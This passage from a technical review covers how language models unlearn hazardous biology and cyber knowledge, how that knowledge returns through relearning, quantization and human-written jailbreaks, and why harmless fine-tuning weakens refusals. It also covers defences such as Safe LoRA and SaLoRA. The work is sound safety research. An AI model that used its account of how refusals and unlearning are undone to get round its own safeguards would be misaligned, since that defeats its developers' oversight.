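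Li and colleagues set c to 50. If M(x) is (1, 0) and h is (0, 1), the target is (1, 50), which is nearly perpendicular to the original vector and about fifty times as long. Rerouting only turns the vector, while RMU also lengthens it. Later papers, including Zou and colleagues', describe RMU as using a random direction instead of the novice one. If a random direction works about as well, the size of the added vector probably matters more than what its direction represents.

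The retain loss is the squared distance between M′(x) and M(x) on harmless text. The total loss is the forget loss plus a multiple of the retain loss. The best multiple ranged from 7 for Yi-34B to 5,000 for Zephyr-7B.

RMU keeps its update small by limiting which layers change, whereas LoRA limits the rank of the change. Li and colleagues trained only the MLP matrices in three neighbouring layers, the one where they measured the loss and the two before it, but any entry in those matrices could change. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, describes an unlearning method called LoKU that trains only LoRA adapter weights. A low-rank update can still damage a model's other abilities. Li and colleagues used LoRA for LLMU, the method that reduced Zephyr's conversation score to 1.00.

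The hazardous biology text came from scientific papers, including those used to write the WMDP questions, and the hazardous cybersecurity text came from the code-sharing site GitHub. The training data did not include the questions themselves. Li and colleagues first collected harmless biology and computing texts for the retain set, but RMU worked better with text from Wikipedia, because the related texts could teach the model what it was supposed to forget. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

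| | Zephyr-7B, before | After | Yi-34B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3% | 64.6% | 88.2% | 81.9% |
| MMLU virology | 52.4% | 22.9% | 56.6% | 27.7% |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0% | 50.0% | 84.0% | 46.0% |

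Scores on hazardous questions fell close to the 25% expected from guessing, while MMLU fell by only 1.5 points on Zephyr and 3.9 on Yi. The method was far more selective than earlier ones. But the MMLU average doesn't show that scores on ordinary virology also fell to about chance, or that much of the models' ability in computer security was lost. The Wikipedia text did little to separate hazardous virology from textbook virology.

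Scores on the 122 withheld biology questions fell similarly to those on the public test, which is good evidence that RMU also affects more sensitive material than the public test contains. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar topics, because the same experts wrote both sets of questions for the same list of threats.

Free-form answers show that RMU's effect differs from ordinary ignorance. *RA²* (2026) describes asking Zephyr which blood cells carry oxygen, in a context that also involved biosecurity. The original model correctly named red blood cells, but after RMU it produced a garbled sentence about a group of people involved in accidents. A novice in biosecurity would still know about red blood cells, or could at least answer coherently.

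### How quickly the scores return

Li and colleagues had some evidence that the knowledge was gone. Probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. An automated search for jailbreaks succeeded on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. They ran this search on only two prompts, one for biology and one for cybersecurity.

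The WMDP Benchmark also reports the main evidence that a model can regain abilities after RMU. When Mistral-7B was trained further on cybersecurity text after RMU, its WMDP-Cyber score recovered. The paper recommends unlearning for models that a provider keeps on its own servers, and states that it does not prevent relearning in open-weight models.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tried to make unlearning last longer with latent adversarial training (LAT). Before each weight update, LAT searches for a small change to the model's internal activity that makes the unwanted output more likely. It then adjusts the weights to produce the wanted output despite that change. For unlearning, the change makes hazardous text easier for the model to predict, and the update trains the model to unlearn the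 text anyway. This is meant to produce a deeper fix, since a shallow one should fail when the internal activity is changed this way.

LAT helped against jailbreaks. Llama-3-8B complied with about 20% of harmful requests on average over six conditions. Refusal training reduced this to 6%, and adding LAT and a related method reduced it to 2%. The model's MMLU score fell by 2.5 points.

For unlearning, Sheshadri and colleagues applied RMU and a simpler method to Zephyr-7B. The simpler method, gradient ascent, lowers the probability that the model gives to hazardous text. They then fine-tuned each model for at most 20 steps on a tiny sample:

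| Method and subject | Original model | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 62.5% | 37.4% | 63.0% |
| With LAT | 62.5% | 26.9% | 55.4% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 43.2% | 28.4% | 35.0% |
| With LAT | 43.2% | 24.4% | 31.0% |

Averaged over both methods and subjects, relearning closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model's score after unlearning without LAT, and 59.9% after unlearning with it. The models with LAT ended with lower scores mostly because they had started lower. For RMU on cybersecurity, relearning added 6.6 points with or without LAT, and for gradient ascent on biology, it added slightly more with LAT. So LAT made the unlearning more thorough, but these two cases don't suggest that it made relearning much slower.

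LAT's advantage is also uncertain for RMU in biology, where models scored 50.3% after relearning without LAT and 43.0% with it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model only three times, and the standard errors are about six and seven points. In *RA²*'s more recent measurements on Zephyr, RMU with LAT scored 31.7% on WMDP biology before relearning, compared with 27.3% for RMU alone, so even LAT's more thorough unlearning may depend on how researchers carry out the training.

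The small size of the fine-tuning matters more than the exact percentages, because a few steps on a tiny sample cannot have taught a model most of the biology in WMDP. The model must have kept much of that knowledge in some form.

### Removed or hidden?

Recovery after longer training is harder to interpret, because the training itself might have taught the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish relearned answers from answers that were never removed. They define removal strictly, using questions that nobody could answer by reasoning, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the weights should be the same, apart from random variation, as they would be if the other year were correct. In mathematical terms, the weights after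 unlearning and the answer have zero mutual information.

Nobody can check directly whether a large model's weights still contain a fact, so Deeb and Roger tested this indirectly. They unlearned a set of independent facts, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Since knowing one fact doesn't help with another, any improvement on the untrained facts must come from information still in the weights. As a check, they ran the test on invented birthdays that a model had never seen, and its best score was 31%, not far above chance.

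They measured recovery by dividing the unlearned model's score after retraining by the original model's score after the same retraining. For knowledge from the model's main training, including a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, the ratio was at least 88% for all three methods they tested, one of which was RMU. Even when they increased RMU's strength until the model had lost most of its other knowledge too, retraining restored most of the forgotten facts.

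Facts that the researchers had added by fine-tuning were easier to remove. When they taught a model invented birthdays and then tried to remove them, two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%, though RMU's rate was still high. Many benchmarks also add fictional facts by fine-tuning and then test whether a method can remove them, so good results on those benchmarks may not carry over to biology that a model learned over months of training.

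Recovering the knowledge shows that it was hidden, but failing to recover it would not prove that it was gone, since a method might hide each fact in a different place. The test also applies only to separate facts, not to skills such as writing code, where practice on one problem helps with the next. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require removing the knowledge, since a model would also be safe if its knowledge were hard enough to reach. However, researchers have often overestimated how hard it is to reach.

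Deeb and Roger point out that human-written jailbreaks recovered hazardous information from RMU models, even though automated attacks and probes had mostly failed. The failed probes were therefore weak evidence about what the weights contained. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) found that many unlearning methods fail even when someone simply asks for the same knowledge in a different form.

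### Looking inside unlearned models

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) found that three unlearning methods stopped the model from outputting the answers it was meant to forget, but probes could still recover those answers from its internal representations.

In the largest survey, *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 398 publicly available models that other researchers had trained on facts about fictional authors and then made to unlearn some of them. They asked each model questions that pointed to a forgotten author without naming them, and kept only the cases where the model did not produce the name. They then translated the representations in the model's middle and later layers into words and checked whether the name was among the ten strongest candidates at any point. They scaled the results so that 0 matches a model that had never learned about those authors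 and 1 matches the original model before unlearning.

Of the 398 models, 85% scored above the never-taught level, and the difference was statistically significant for 73%. The median was 0.69 overall and 0.88 for RMU. NPO, which trains a model to treat the answers it is meant to forget as bad ones, had a median of zero, but 46% of its models still scored above the never-taught level. These facts came from fine-tuning, so they should have been among the easier ones to remove.

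When Song and colleagues fine-tuned the models, those with higher scores recovered forgotten knowledge faster and more completely, so the traces help predict recovery. The scores did not predict which facts would return. The researchers also trained models to score low on this measure. The scores fell, but the models then recovered more of the forgotten knowledge than before. The training had hidden this knowledge from the measure. A developer can use such a test to choose between finished models, but training a model to do well on the test makes it unreliable.

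*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows, in a very small network, how training can hide information without deleting it. Each unit in this network outputs nothing until its input passes a threshold. Training can push a feature just below that threshold, where it has no effect on the output but remains largely intact. Resetting a single number to its value before the training partly restores the feature's effect. The paper notes that language models may work differently.

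*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that relearning easily reverses unlearning in language models because existing methods separate the representations of forgotten and retained text mainly along a few dominant directions. Changes along the many weaker directions mostly survive relearning, so the paper proposes a method that changes representations along both. Low-rank training is useful for refusals because it changes only a few directions, which makes the change easy to confine. If this explanation is right, that may also make the change easy to undo.

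Small changes to a model's weights can disappear without further training. People often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory. Song and colleagues cite work in which this rounding erased the small changes made by unlearning and restored much of the forgotten knowledge. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, avoid this problem by leaving the weights unchanged. Their method checks whether a question concerns a forbidden topic and, if so, rotates the model's representations as it answers. They state that the knowledge stays in the weights, and they intend the method for models whose weights are not public.

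In the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), most methods that raise a model's error on unwanted text fall into the lowest category, where the model stops giving the answers but may still hold the knowledge. The surest way to keep knowledge out of a model is never to teach it, as O'Brien and colleagues did by filtering the training data. Rerouting and RMU can make a model's answers useless under many attacks, but there is strong evidence that RMU leaves most of the knowledge in the model.

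### Making relearning slow

If the knowledge is still in the weights, a developer can try to make it slow to recover. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, November 2026) treats this as a problem about the shape of the loss, the error that fine-tuning reduces step by step. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss changes fastest and how steep it is in that direction. Where the loss is nearly flat, each step reduces it only slightly.

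Progress is also slow when the loss curves sharply in some directions and gently in others, because steps short enough for the sharp directions make little headway along the gentle ones. The condition number κ is the ratio of the sharpest curvature to the gentlest. In a standard result for simple, bowl-shaped losses, each step multiplies the upper limit on the squared distance to the best solution by

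1 − 1/κ

With κ = 2 the limit halves at each step, while with κ = 1,000 it falls by only 0.1%. But this limits only how slow training can be, so actual training may be much faster. Earlier work on immunization relied on a high condition number. Nguyen and colleagues also prove a limit on how fast training can be, which depends on the steepness as well.

Their method, BECON, therefore aims for both. During refusal or unlearning training, a flatness term in the loss penalizes any large gain from a single small step of harmful training, and curvature terms increase the spread between sharp and gentle curvature. In one experiment, a Llama-2-7B model with ordinary refusal training gave harmful replies 23.9% of the time after fine-tuning on user-supplied data in which a fifth of the examples were harmful. The curvature terms alone reduced this to 20.1%, the flatness term alone to 10.4%, and both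 together to 3.7%.

Nguyen and colleagues also added BECON to NPO to unlearn hazardous biology in Zephyr-7B. With NPO alone, accuracy on WMDP biology rose from 26% to 51% after three passes of relearning, and to 63% when they used 60 training samples. With BECON, it stayed at 26% in the first test and rose to 36% in the second. BECON helped much more than LAT did, although the two studies used different unlearning methods and relearning tests.

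BECON may have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that unlearning often hides knowledge, and their method works by obstructing the training that would bring it back. Deeb and Roger had warned that slow relearning is poor evidence of removal for methods that obstruct retraining. When they tested RepNoise, an earlier defence designed to hinder fine-tuning, they searched thoroughly for effective training settings and recovered as much as they got by fine-tuning an unprotected model.

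In BECON's own tests, its protection of refusals weakened as the attacker trained for longer. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a protected Llama-2-7B on harmful examples alone, as someone with the downloaded weights could. After 5 passes through the data, 1% of its replies to malicious prompts were harmful. This rose to 27% after 20 passes and 52.5% after 100, close to the 55–56% for RepNoise and another earlier defence, TAR. They conclude that BECON "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it". The protection also lowered scores on tests of general ability, by half a point on MMLU and about four points on each of two tests of science questions and common sense.

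## Why does later fine-tuning weaken refusals?

Fine-tuning a model on entirely harmless examples can weaken its refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, were among the first to report this. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, and its rate of harmful replies rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Both models consistently lost more of their safety in four of the eleven categories, including malware, than in the others.

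### How often harmless data does this

In November 2026, Cao, Lyu and colleagues published a much larger study, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight chat models. Three of their five datasets contain varied instructions, with general ones in Alpaca and Dolly and programming ones in Code-Alpaca. The other two each teach a single task, which is solving school mathematics problems in GSM8K and answering medical exam questions in MedQA.

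In most runs, the researchers trained a rank-16 adapter on 1,600 examples. They repeated each run with three random seeds. For two models, they also trained all the weights, using only the instruction datasets. They then gave every model 288 harmful requests, and another language model judged which replies complied.

| Model | Before | After instruction data | After task data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 0.3–1.4% |
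| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23–34% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46–92% | 22–28% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 10–24% | 1.7–5.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 7–48% | 0.3–36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 10–36% | 0.7–1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13–22% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11–22% | 0.3–2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 0.7% | 54–84% | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B, all weights | 3.1% | 41–71% | not tested |

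Cao and colleagues count refusals as weakened if harmful compliance rises by at least 10 points. Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs on the first seven models, with a median rise of 22 points. Dolly weakened them in 18 runs and Code-Alpaca in 15. Task data had little effect, except that GSM8K raised OLMo-2-13B's harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points.

The results also varied with the random seed. Three runs of Qwen3-14B on Code-Alpaca differed only in their seed but ended at 10%, 13% and 36%. A user who tests one fine-tuned model therefore can't assume that a second run on the same data will be as safe.

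Fine-tuning on narrow task data can also weaken refusals. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, and the share of its replies that were harmful rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training it to write database queries raised the share to 15.4%, while training it on GSM8K maths problems raised it only to 3.3%. The share for a Gemma model hardly changed after training on any of the three tasks.

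Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did in both models where Cao and colleagues compared them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because the adapters changed only the attention matrices and the learning rates differed. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern on Llama-3.1-8B, which gave harmful replies to 6.2% of requests before fine-tuning. After 100 Alpaca examples, the rate was 75.4% with full fine-tuning and 2.4% with LoRA. After 5,000 examples, the rate with LoRA was 44.8% on Llama but only 9.1% on Qwen2.5-7B, so how long LoRA's advantage lasts depends on the model.

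Although LoRA has milder side effects, someone can still use it to remove refusals deliberately. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues showed that this could be done cheaply on a large open-weight model.

### Harmful requests remain distinguishable

When refusals weaken, the model's internal activity may no longer differ between harmful and harmless requests, or it may differ as before but lead to a refusal less often. Measuring the refusal rate doesn't show which has happened, and the two problems need different repairs.

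Cao and colleagues used linear probes to find out which had happened. A linear probe takes the list of numbers h by which a layer represents one token (a word or piece of a word), gives every number a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

The researchers chose the weights w and the constant b so that harmful requests scored high and harmless ones low in the original model. They then applied the same probe to the fine-tuned versions, without retraining it, to test whether it could still tell the two kinds of request apart. A newly trained probe might succeed by finding the information about harmfulness in a different form.

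They read the activity at two points. One is the last token of the request. The other comes slightly later, because chat models insert a short fixed text between the request and the reply. At the end of that text the model computes the first token of its reply. At each point,

separation = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / spread of the scores

The table gives the median separation as a share of its value in the original model.

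| Where the probe reads | Refusals kept | Refusals weakened |
|---|---|---|
| End of the request | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Just before the reply | 0.87 | 0.38 |

At the end of the request, all 138 models retained at least 0.97 of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the reply, harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless requests had stayed in place. Less separation remained at this point in models whose harmful compliance had risen more, with a rank correlation of −0.87.

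Single requests show the same shift. On a scale where the original model's average harmless request scores 0 and its average harmful request scores 1, a request for help with robbing a bank scored 1.02 in Llama-3.1-8B just before the reply. After Alpaca training the score fell to 0.52 and the model complied, while after GSM8K training it stayed at 1.01 and the model refused. The score for a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home fell further, from 0.97 to 0.30, but the model still refused, so the score reflects a tendency to refuse but does not determine whether the model refuses.

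### What the probes leave open

A probe can show that information is present in a form that a weighted sum can read, without showing that the model uses it. In *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), probes identified sensitive Chinese political topics with at least 93.8% accuracy in each of four models, even though the models' replies on those topics were very different. One model mostly produced propaganda, and another mostly gave accurate answers.

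Probes can also succeed for the wrong reason. Frank found that they could reach 100% accuracy on arbitrarily shuffled labels, and fell to chance only when tested on a category left out of their training. Cao and colleagues' probes worked equally well when the harmful and harmless requests were the same length, but were weaker on requests from other collections, even before fine-tuning. On those requests, models with weakened refusals retained 0.84 of the separation at the end of the request and 0.46 just before the reply. So some of the near-perfect result comes from differences between the original collections, but the difference between the two positions remains.

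Cao and colleagues do not claim that the loss of separation causes the rise in harmful compliance. After 25 of 200 training steps, half the separation at the position just before the reply had gone, while harmful compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points. This timing is consistent with the lost separation causing the compliance, but also with the training causing both. Fine-tuning also disturbs this position in ways unrelated to harm, since a probe for the length of the request lost separation there too, although less of it.

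In a more direct test, Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's activity from the original model into a fine-tuned one, at the point where the reply begins. This restored 97% of the lead that refusal words had held over compliant ones. They conclude that the final layers cause the change, but copying the final layer's activity would have this effect wherever in the network the change began, because that activity almost directly determines the first word. In Cao and colleagues' models, the difference between weakened and intact refusals appeared between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, which suggests that the change begins before the final layers.

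### A few directions

One possible explanation is that refusal depends on only a few directions in the model's activations. This would make it possible to train refusal with a low-rank update, but it would also mean that later fine-tuning could weaken refusal by disturbing only those directions.

Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive refusals and correct answers to science questions are to small changes in the weights. The most important direction in each matrix accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science. Refusal is more concentrated by this measure, but not drastically so, since they estimated 8 important directions for refusals and 11 for science. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, sensitivity in one of the final layer's matrices had risen 11-fold for refusals and only 1.2-fold for science.

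In *RAS*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a refusal direction predicts behaviour. They defined the direction as the average difference between a chat model's activity on unsafe and safe prompts, then scored 18 variants of three chat models by how closely they still followed it. The score had a correlation of 0.93 with how rarely the variants complied with harmful requests, and it ranked 83% of pairs of variants correctly, but it rated one Llama variant as much safer than it was. The direction may also mix refusal with the recognition of harm, and Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning affects the two differently.

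Frank's experiments suggest that refusal depends on components spread across several layers of the network. In three models that had not been fine-tuned further, he found a component in the middle layers that helps start a refusal and later components that strengthen it. Disabling the middle-layer component in Phi-4-mini left all 30 tested refusals in place, while intervening on 26 components across several layers reduced the number to 18.

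Refusal's dependence on a few directions among thousands can explain why it breaks easily once something disturbs them, but not why training on recipes or spreadsheets would disturb them. With so few directions involved, an unrelated update could just as well leave them unchanged.

### The first words of the reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals because safety training mostly changes how a reply begins, and ordinary fine-tuning also changes the beginning most.

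They took harmful answers and compared, token by token, the probabilities that a chat model and its original base model gave to what came next. The measure was the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities p and q are identical and grows as they differ:

D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens of the answer than later on. A base model without safety training also becomes much safer when its reply is made to start with a refusal. The base Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making such openings likely.

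Harmless fine-tuning changes how replies open because chat models assign very high probability to stock phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while most task data goes straight to the answer. This mismatch produces large weight updates for the first few tokens, which may also change how the model begins a refusal. The timing of the increase in harmful replies is consistent with this explanation. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, they rose from 1.5% to 22.1% within the first ten steps of training on conversation summaries, and only to 25.5% after more than 600 steps.

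Qi and colleagues then penalised changes to the first five tokens during fine-tuning, and the rate of harmful replies after the summary training fell from 23.4% to 3.2%. The penalty may have contributed little to this drop, because those runs also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, and a control experiment that did this without the penalty gave 3.8%. For harmless data, large early updates seem to have been the problem, and they need not weaken refusals by changing the first words. Raising the learning rate gradually doesn't always preserve refusals, though. Cao and colleagues did so in their LoRA runs, and the models still lost refusals.

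A different experiment supports the explanation better. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which the response often began a harmful answer before refusing, so that refusing no longer depended on the opening. After the same summary training, 2.1% of the model's replies were harmful, even without a penalty or gradual start. The extra examples also trained the model further to refuse, which may account for part of the improvement.

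Guo and colleagues found that starting a model's reply with words such as "I'm sorry" could restore refusals after harmless fine-tuning. This cut harmful replies from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama-3.1-8B and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. They infer that the model's safety training survived in a hidden form, but Llama-2's base model, which never had safety training, responded to such openings in the same way. They also cite a test in which a model was trained on 100 harmless examples, after which ten refusal examples were enough to eliminate harmful replies. This fast recovery suggests that the model did not have to relearn which requests are harmful, much as fast relearning suggests that a model still holds knowledge it was trained to forget.

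*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) describes safety training as acting mainly through a small set of tokens, identified by comparing the chat and base versions of Qwen2.5-7B. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment and a decision before it replies. The effect of that training spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision, so the effect of safety training doesn't have to be concentrated in the opening words.

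### The pull of pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, look for the cause in the amount of training. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, uses vastly more text than safety training does. They treat a model as a way of compressing its training data and derive a rule for what happens when someone adds a little new data:

pretraining data × loss of fit to it ≈ safety data × loss of fit to it

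If there is a million times more pretraining text than safety data, later fine-tuning should worsen the model's fit to the safety data about a million times faster than its fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more under the same pull. The derivation assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution and that the model learned from all of the data together, whereas developers train in stages.

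The researchers trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on a smaller number of unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but their safety declined faster and they ended up less safe than models trained on fewer. The decline then slowed, which the researchers interpret as the models getting close to their pretrained behaviour. Safety also declined faster at first in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

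These experiments used unsafe examples for the later fine-tuning, so they provide little direct evidence about harmless data, and results with harmless data only partly agree with them. Guo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B either 256 or about 10,000 extra refusal examples before fine-tuning it on harmless data. The version with more refusal training then gave harmful replies 59.6% of the time, compared with 85.7% for the other, although these figures average only two seeds. Size didn't have the predicted effect in Cao and colleagues' Qwen3 models either. The 32B model lost fewer refusals than the 8B one, but Qwen had also trained the two differently.

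### Where the explanations meet

These accounts mostly answer different questions. The work on directions locates refusal in the model's internal activity, the work on first words locates it in the reply, and Ji and colleagues try to explain why it weakens before older abilities do. Together, the accounts fit the probe results well. Cao and colleagues cite evidence that base models already represent harmful requests differently from harmless ones. This suggests that the model learns the distinction in pretraining, and that safety training only links it to the opening of a refusal. Harmless fine-tuning would then weaken this newer link and leave the distinction intact.

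These explanations differ on what makes refusals last. If it depends on the amount of safety training relative to pretraining, rearranging the same refusal examples would help little. But Qi and colleagues' results suggest that the form of the examples matters a great deal, since 256 unusual ones made a large difference to a model that had already had extensive safety training.

None of the explanations predicts which harmless data will weaken refusals. Cao and colleagues trained their models on the same number of examples from Alpaca and GSM8K, and GSM8K solutions also skip the friendly opening, but only Alpaca consistently weakened refusals. A plausible reason is that instruction data such as Alpaca covers many subjects and its requests take the same forms as harmful ones, such as asking for a list or a set of steps. Training on it may teach a model to answer any request, whereas training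 on GSM8K may teach it only to answer mathematics problems. This would not explain why GSM8K weakened OLMo-2-13B's refusals in all three runs.

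## Can a provider that runs the fine-tuning preserve refusals?

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can check the data, constrain the training and repair the trained adapter, so it does not have to predict which data will weaken refusals. Once the weights are public, a well-meaning user can still apply these methods, but nobody can make a malicious user do so.

A provider can start by inspecting the data, but the subject of the examples is a poor guide to how much they weaken refusals. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on three sets of 300 harmful examples. Two sets concerned cyberattacks and the third covered harmful requests in general. The general set, which a search for malware alone would have missed, weakened refusals of malicious programming requests the most. After training on it,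 the model complied with 92% to 98% of such requests on three benchmarks.

Several low-rank methods therefore try to preserve refusals without identifying the harmful examples.

### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, correct an adapter after training and need no data to do it. They start from two versions of a model that developers often publish together: a base model without safety training (unaligned) and the chat model trained from it (aligned). For each weight matrix they compute

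V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

V records how alignment training changed the matrix. Hsu and colleagues suspect that refusals weaken when an adapter's update ΔW (the product BA) points away from these changes. Their remedy is to project the update, which means keeping only the part that lies along V's directions. The standard projection matrix is

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

They mostly use a substitute that takes about 1/250 of the time to compute:

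C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

Here ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. C also rescales the update, giving more weight to the directions that alignment training changed most, so it is not a strict projection.

Projecting every layer would remove much of what the customer wanted the model to learn. Safe LoRA therefore replaces ΔW with CΔW only in layers where the cosine similarity between the two is below a threshold τ. When the task was summarising conversations, projecting about 11% of the layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 35% in Llama-3-8B gave the best balance between safety and task performance.

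The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Before fine-tuning, this model answered 3.0% of the harmful test requests without a refusal phrase. Task performance is a score out of 10 for conversation and the overlap with reference summaries for summarization.

| Training data | No refusal phrase, LoRA | No refusal phrase, Safe LoRA | Task score, LoRA | Task score, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
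| 100 harmful examples | 95.8% | 3.0% | 4.54 | 6.34 |
| 1,000 summaries, 100 harmful examples | 45.5% | 8.8% | 50.7% | 49.8% |
| About 50,000 Alpaca instructions | 86.7% | 6.7% | 5.06 | 5.62 |

In the first row, where the data was wholly harmful, Hsu and colleagues projected every layer, and the resulting model matched the original almost exactly on safety and conversation. This is less impressive than it looks, because a provider could get the same result by discarding the adapter. We would expect such a match if the projection had removed nearly the whole update. The second row is the more useful test, since the model kept nearly all of its improvement at summarising (its starting score was 34%).

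The third row probably exaggerates the harm done by Alpaca. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of those replies at 2.25 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.66 after training on harmful examples alone. Many replies evidently lacked a refusal phrase without being very harmful.

Mixing ten safety examples into the training data is simpler than Safe LoRA and sometimes worked as well. On Llama-3-8B, with the same mixture of summaries and harmful examples, Safe LoRA cut the share of replies without a refusal phrase from 20.6% to 10.3%. The ten safety examples cut it to 8.5%, with almost the same summarising score. But they made little difference when mixed into 50,000 Alpaca instructions, where 80% of replies still lacked a refusal phrase.

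### SaLoRA

Safe LoRA needs an unaligned version of the model, which not every provider has. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, use safety examples instead of an unaligned model, and constrain the adapter while it trains. They run about 300 harmful requests with safe replies through the original model and find the 32 strongest directions in each layer's output. With these directions as the columns of a matrix U, they compute a fixed matrix

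C = I − UUᵀ

I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged, and UUᵀ picks out the part of a vector that lies along the safety directions. SaLoRA adds CBA to the layer where ordinary LoRA adds BA. The adapter therefore cannot change the layer's output along the 32 safety directions, whatever values training gives A and B.

The fixed matrix also makes training harder, so SaLoRA replaces LoRA's usual starting values for A and B with values derived from the strongest directions of the original weights and from the layer's outputs on a sample of the customer's data. It then subtracts the starting product from the frozen weights, so the model initially behaves as before. SaLoRA averaged 62.9% on eight tests of commonsense questions at rank 16, compared with 59.2% for ordinary LoRA. Without these starting values, it did worse than LoRA on such questions.

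Li, Si and colleagues trained four chat models on Alpaca and used a safety classifier to judge replies to harmful requests. These are the shares judged harmful at rank 16:

| Model | Before | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.0% | 15.7% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

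These experiments used only harmless training data, so they don't show whether SaLoRA can withstand a malicious customer. The test requests and the safety examples also both came from AdvBench, so the 32 directions may protect less well against other kinds of requests.

### CSULoRA and gradual shrinking

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, May 2026) returns to correcting the finished adapter. It computes V as Safe LoRA does and keeps enough of its main directions to account for 95% of the sum of its squared singular values. Because a weight matrix turns inputs into outputs, the method finds these directions on both the input and output sides. It then splits the update into four parts, according to whether its input side, its output side, both or neither lie within the main directions of V.

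The part that lies within them on both sides stays as it is. CSULoRA multiplies each of the other three by

1 / (1 + λ), where λ = E_part / (E_kept + 0.05 × E_total)

E is the sum of the squared entries in a part. CSULoRA barely changes a suspect part that is small compared with the kept part, but shrinks one that dominates the update a lot. It then compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank.

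A vector of two numbers can represent the update. The first is the update's component along the safety direction, and the second is its component outside that direction. The Safe LoRA column uses an exact projection and a threshold of 0.5.

| Original update | Safe LoRA | CSULoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 0.81) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.48) | (0, 2) |

For (2, 1), the similarity between the update and its projection (2, 0) is 0.89, above the threshold, so Safe LoRA leaves the update unchanged. For (1, 2), the similarity is 0.45, below the threshold, so Safe LoRA sets the second number to 0. CSULoRA shrinks the second number in both cases. For (1, 2), λ is 4 / (1 + 0.05 × 5) = 3.2, so the second number shrinks from 2 to 2 / (1 + 3.2) = 0.48.

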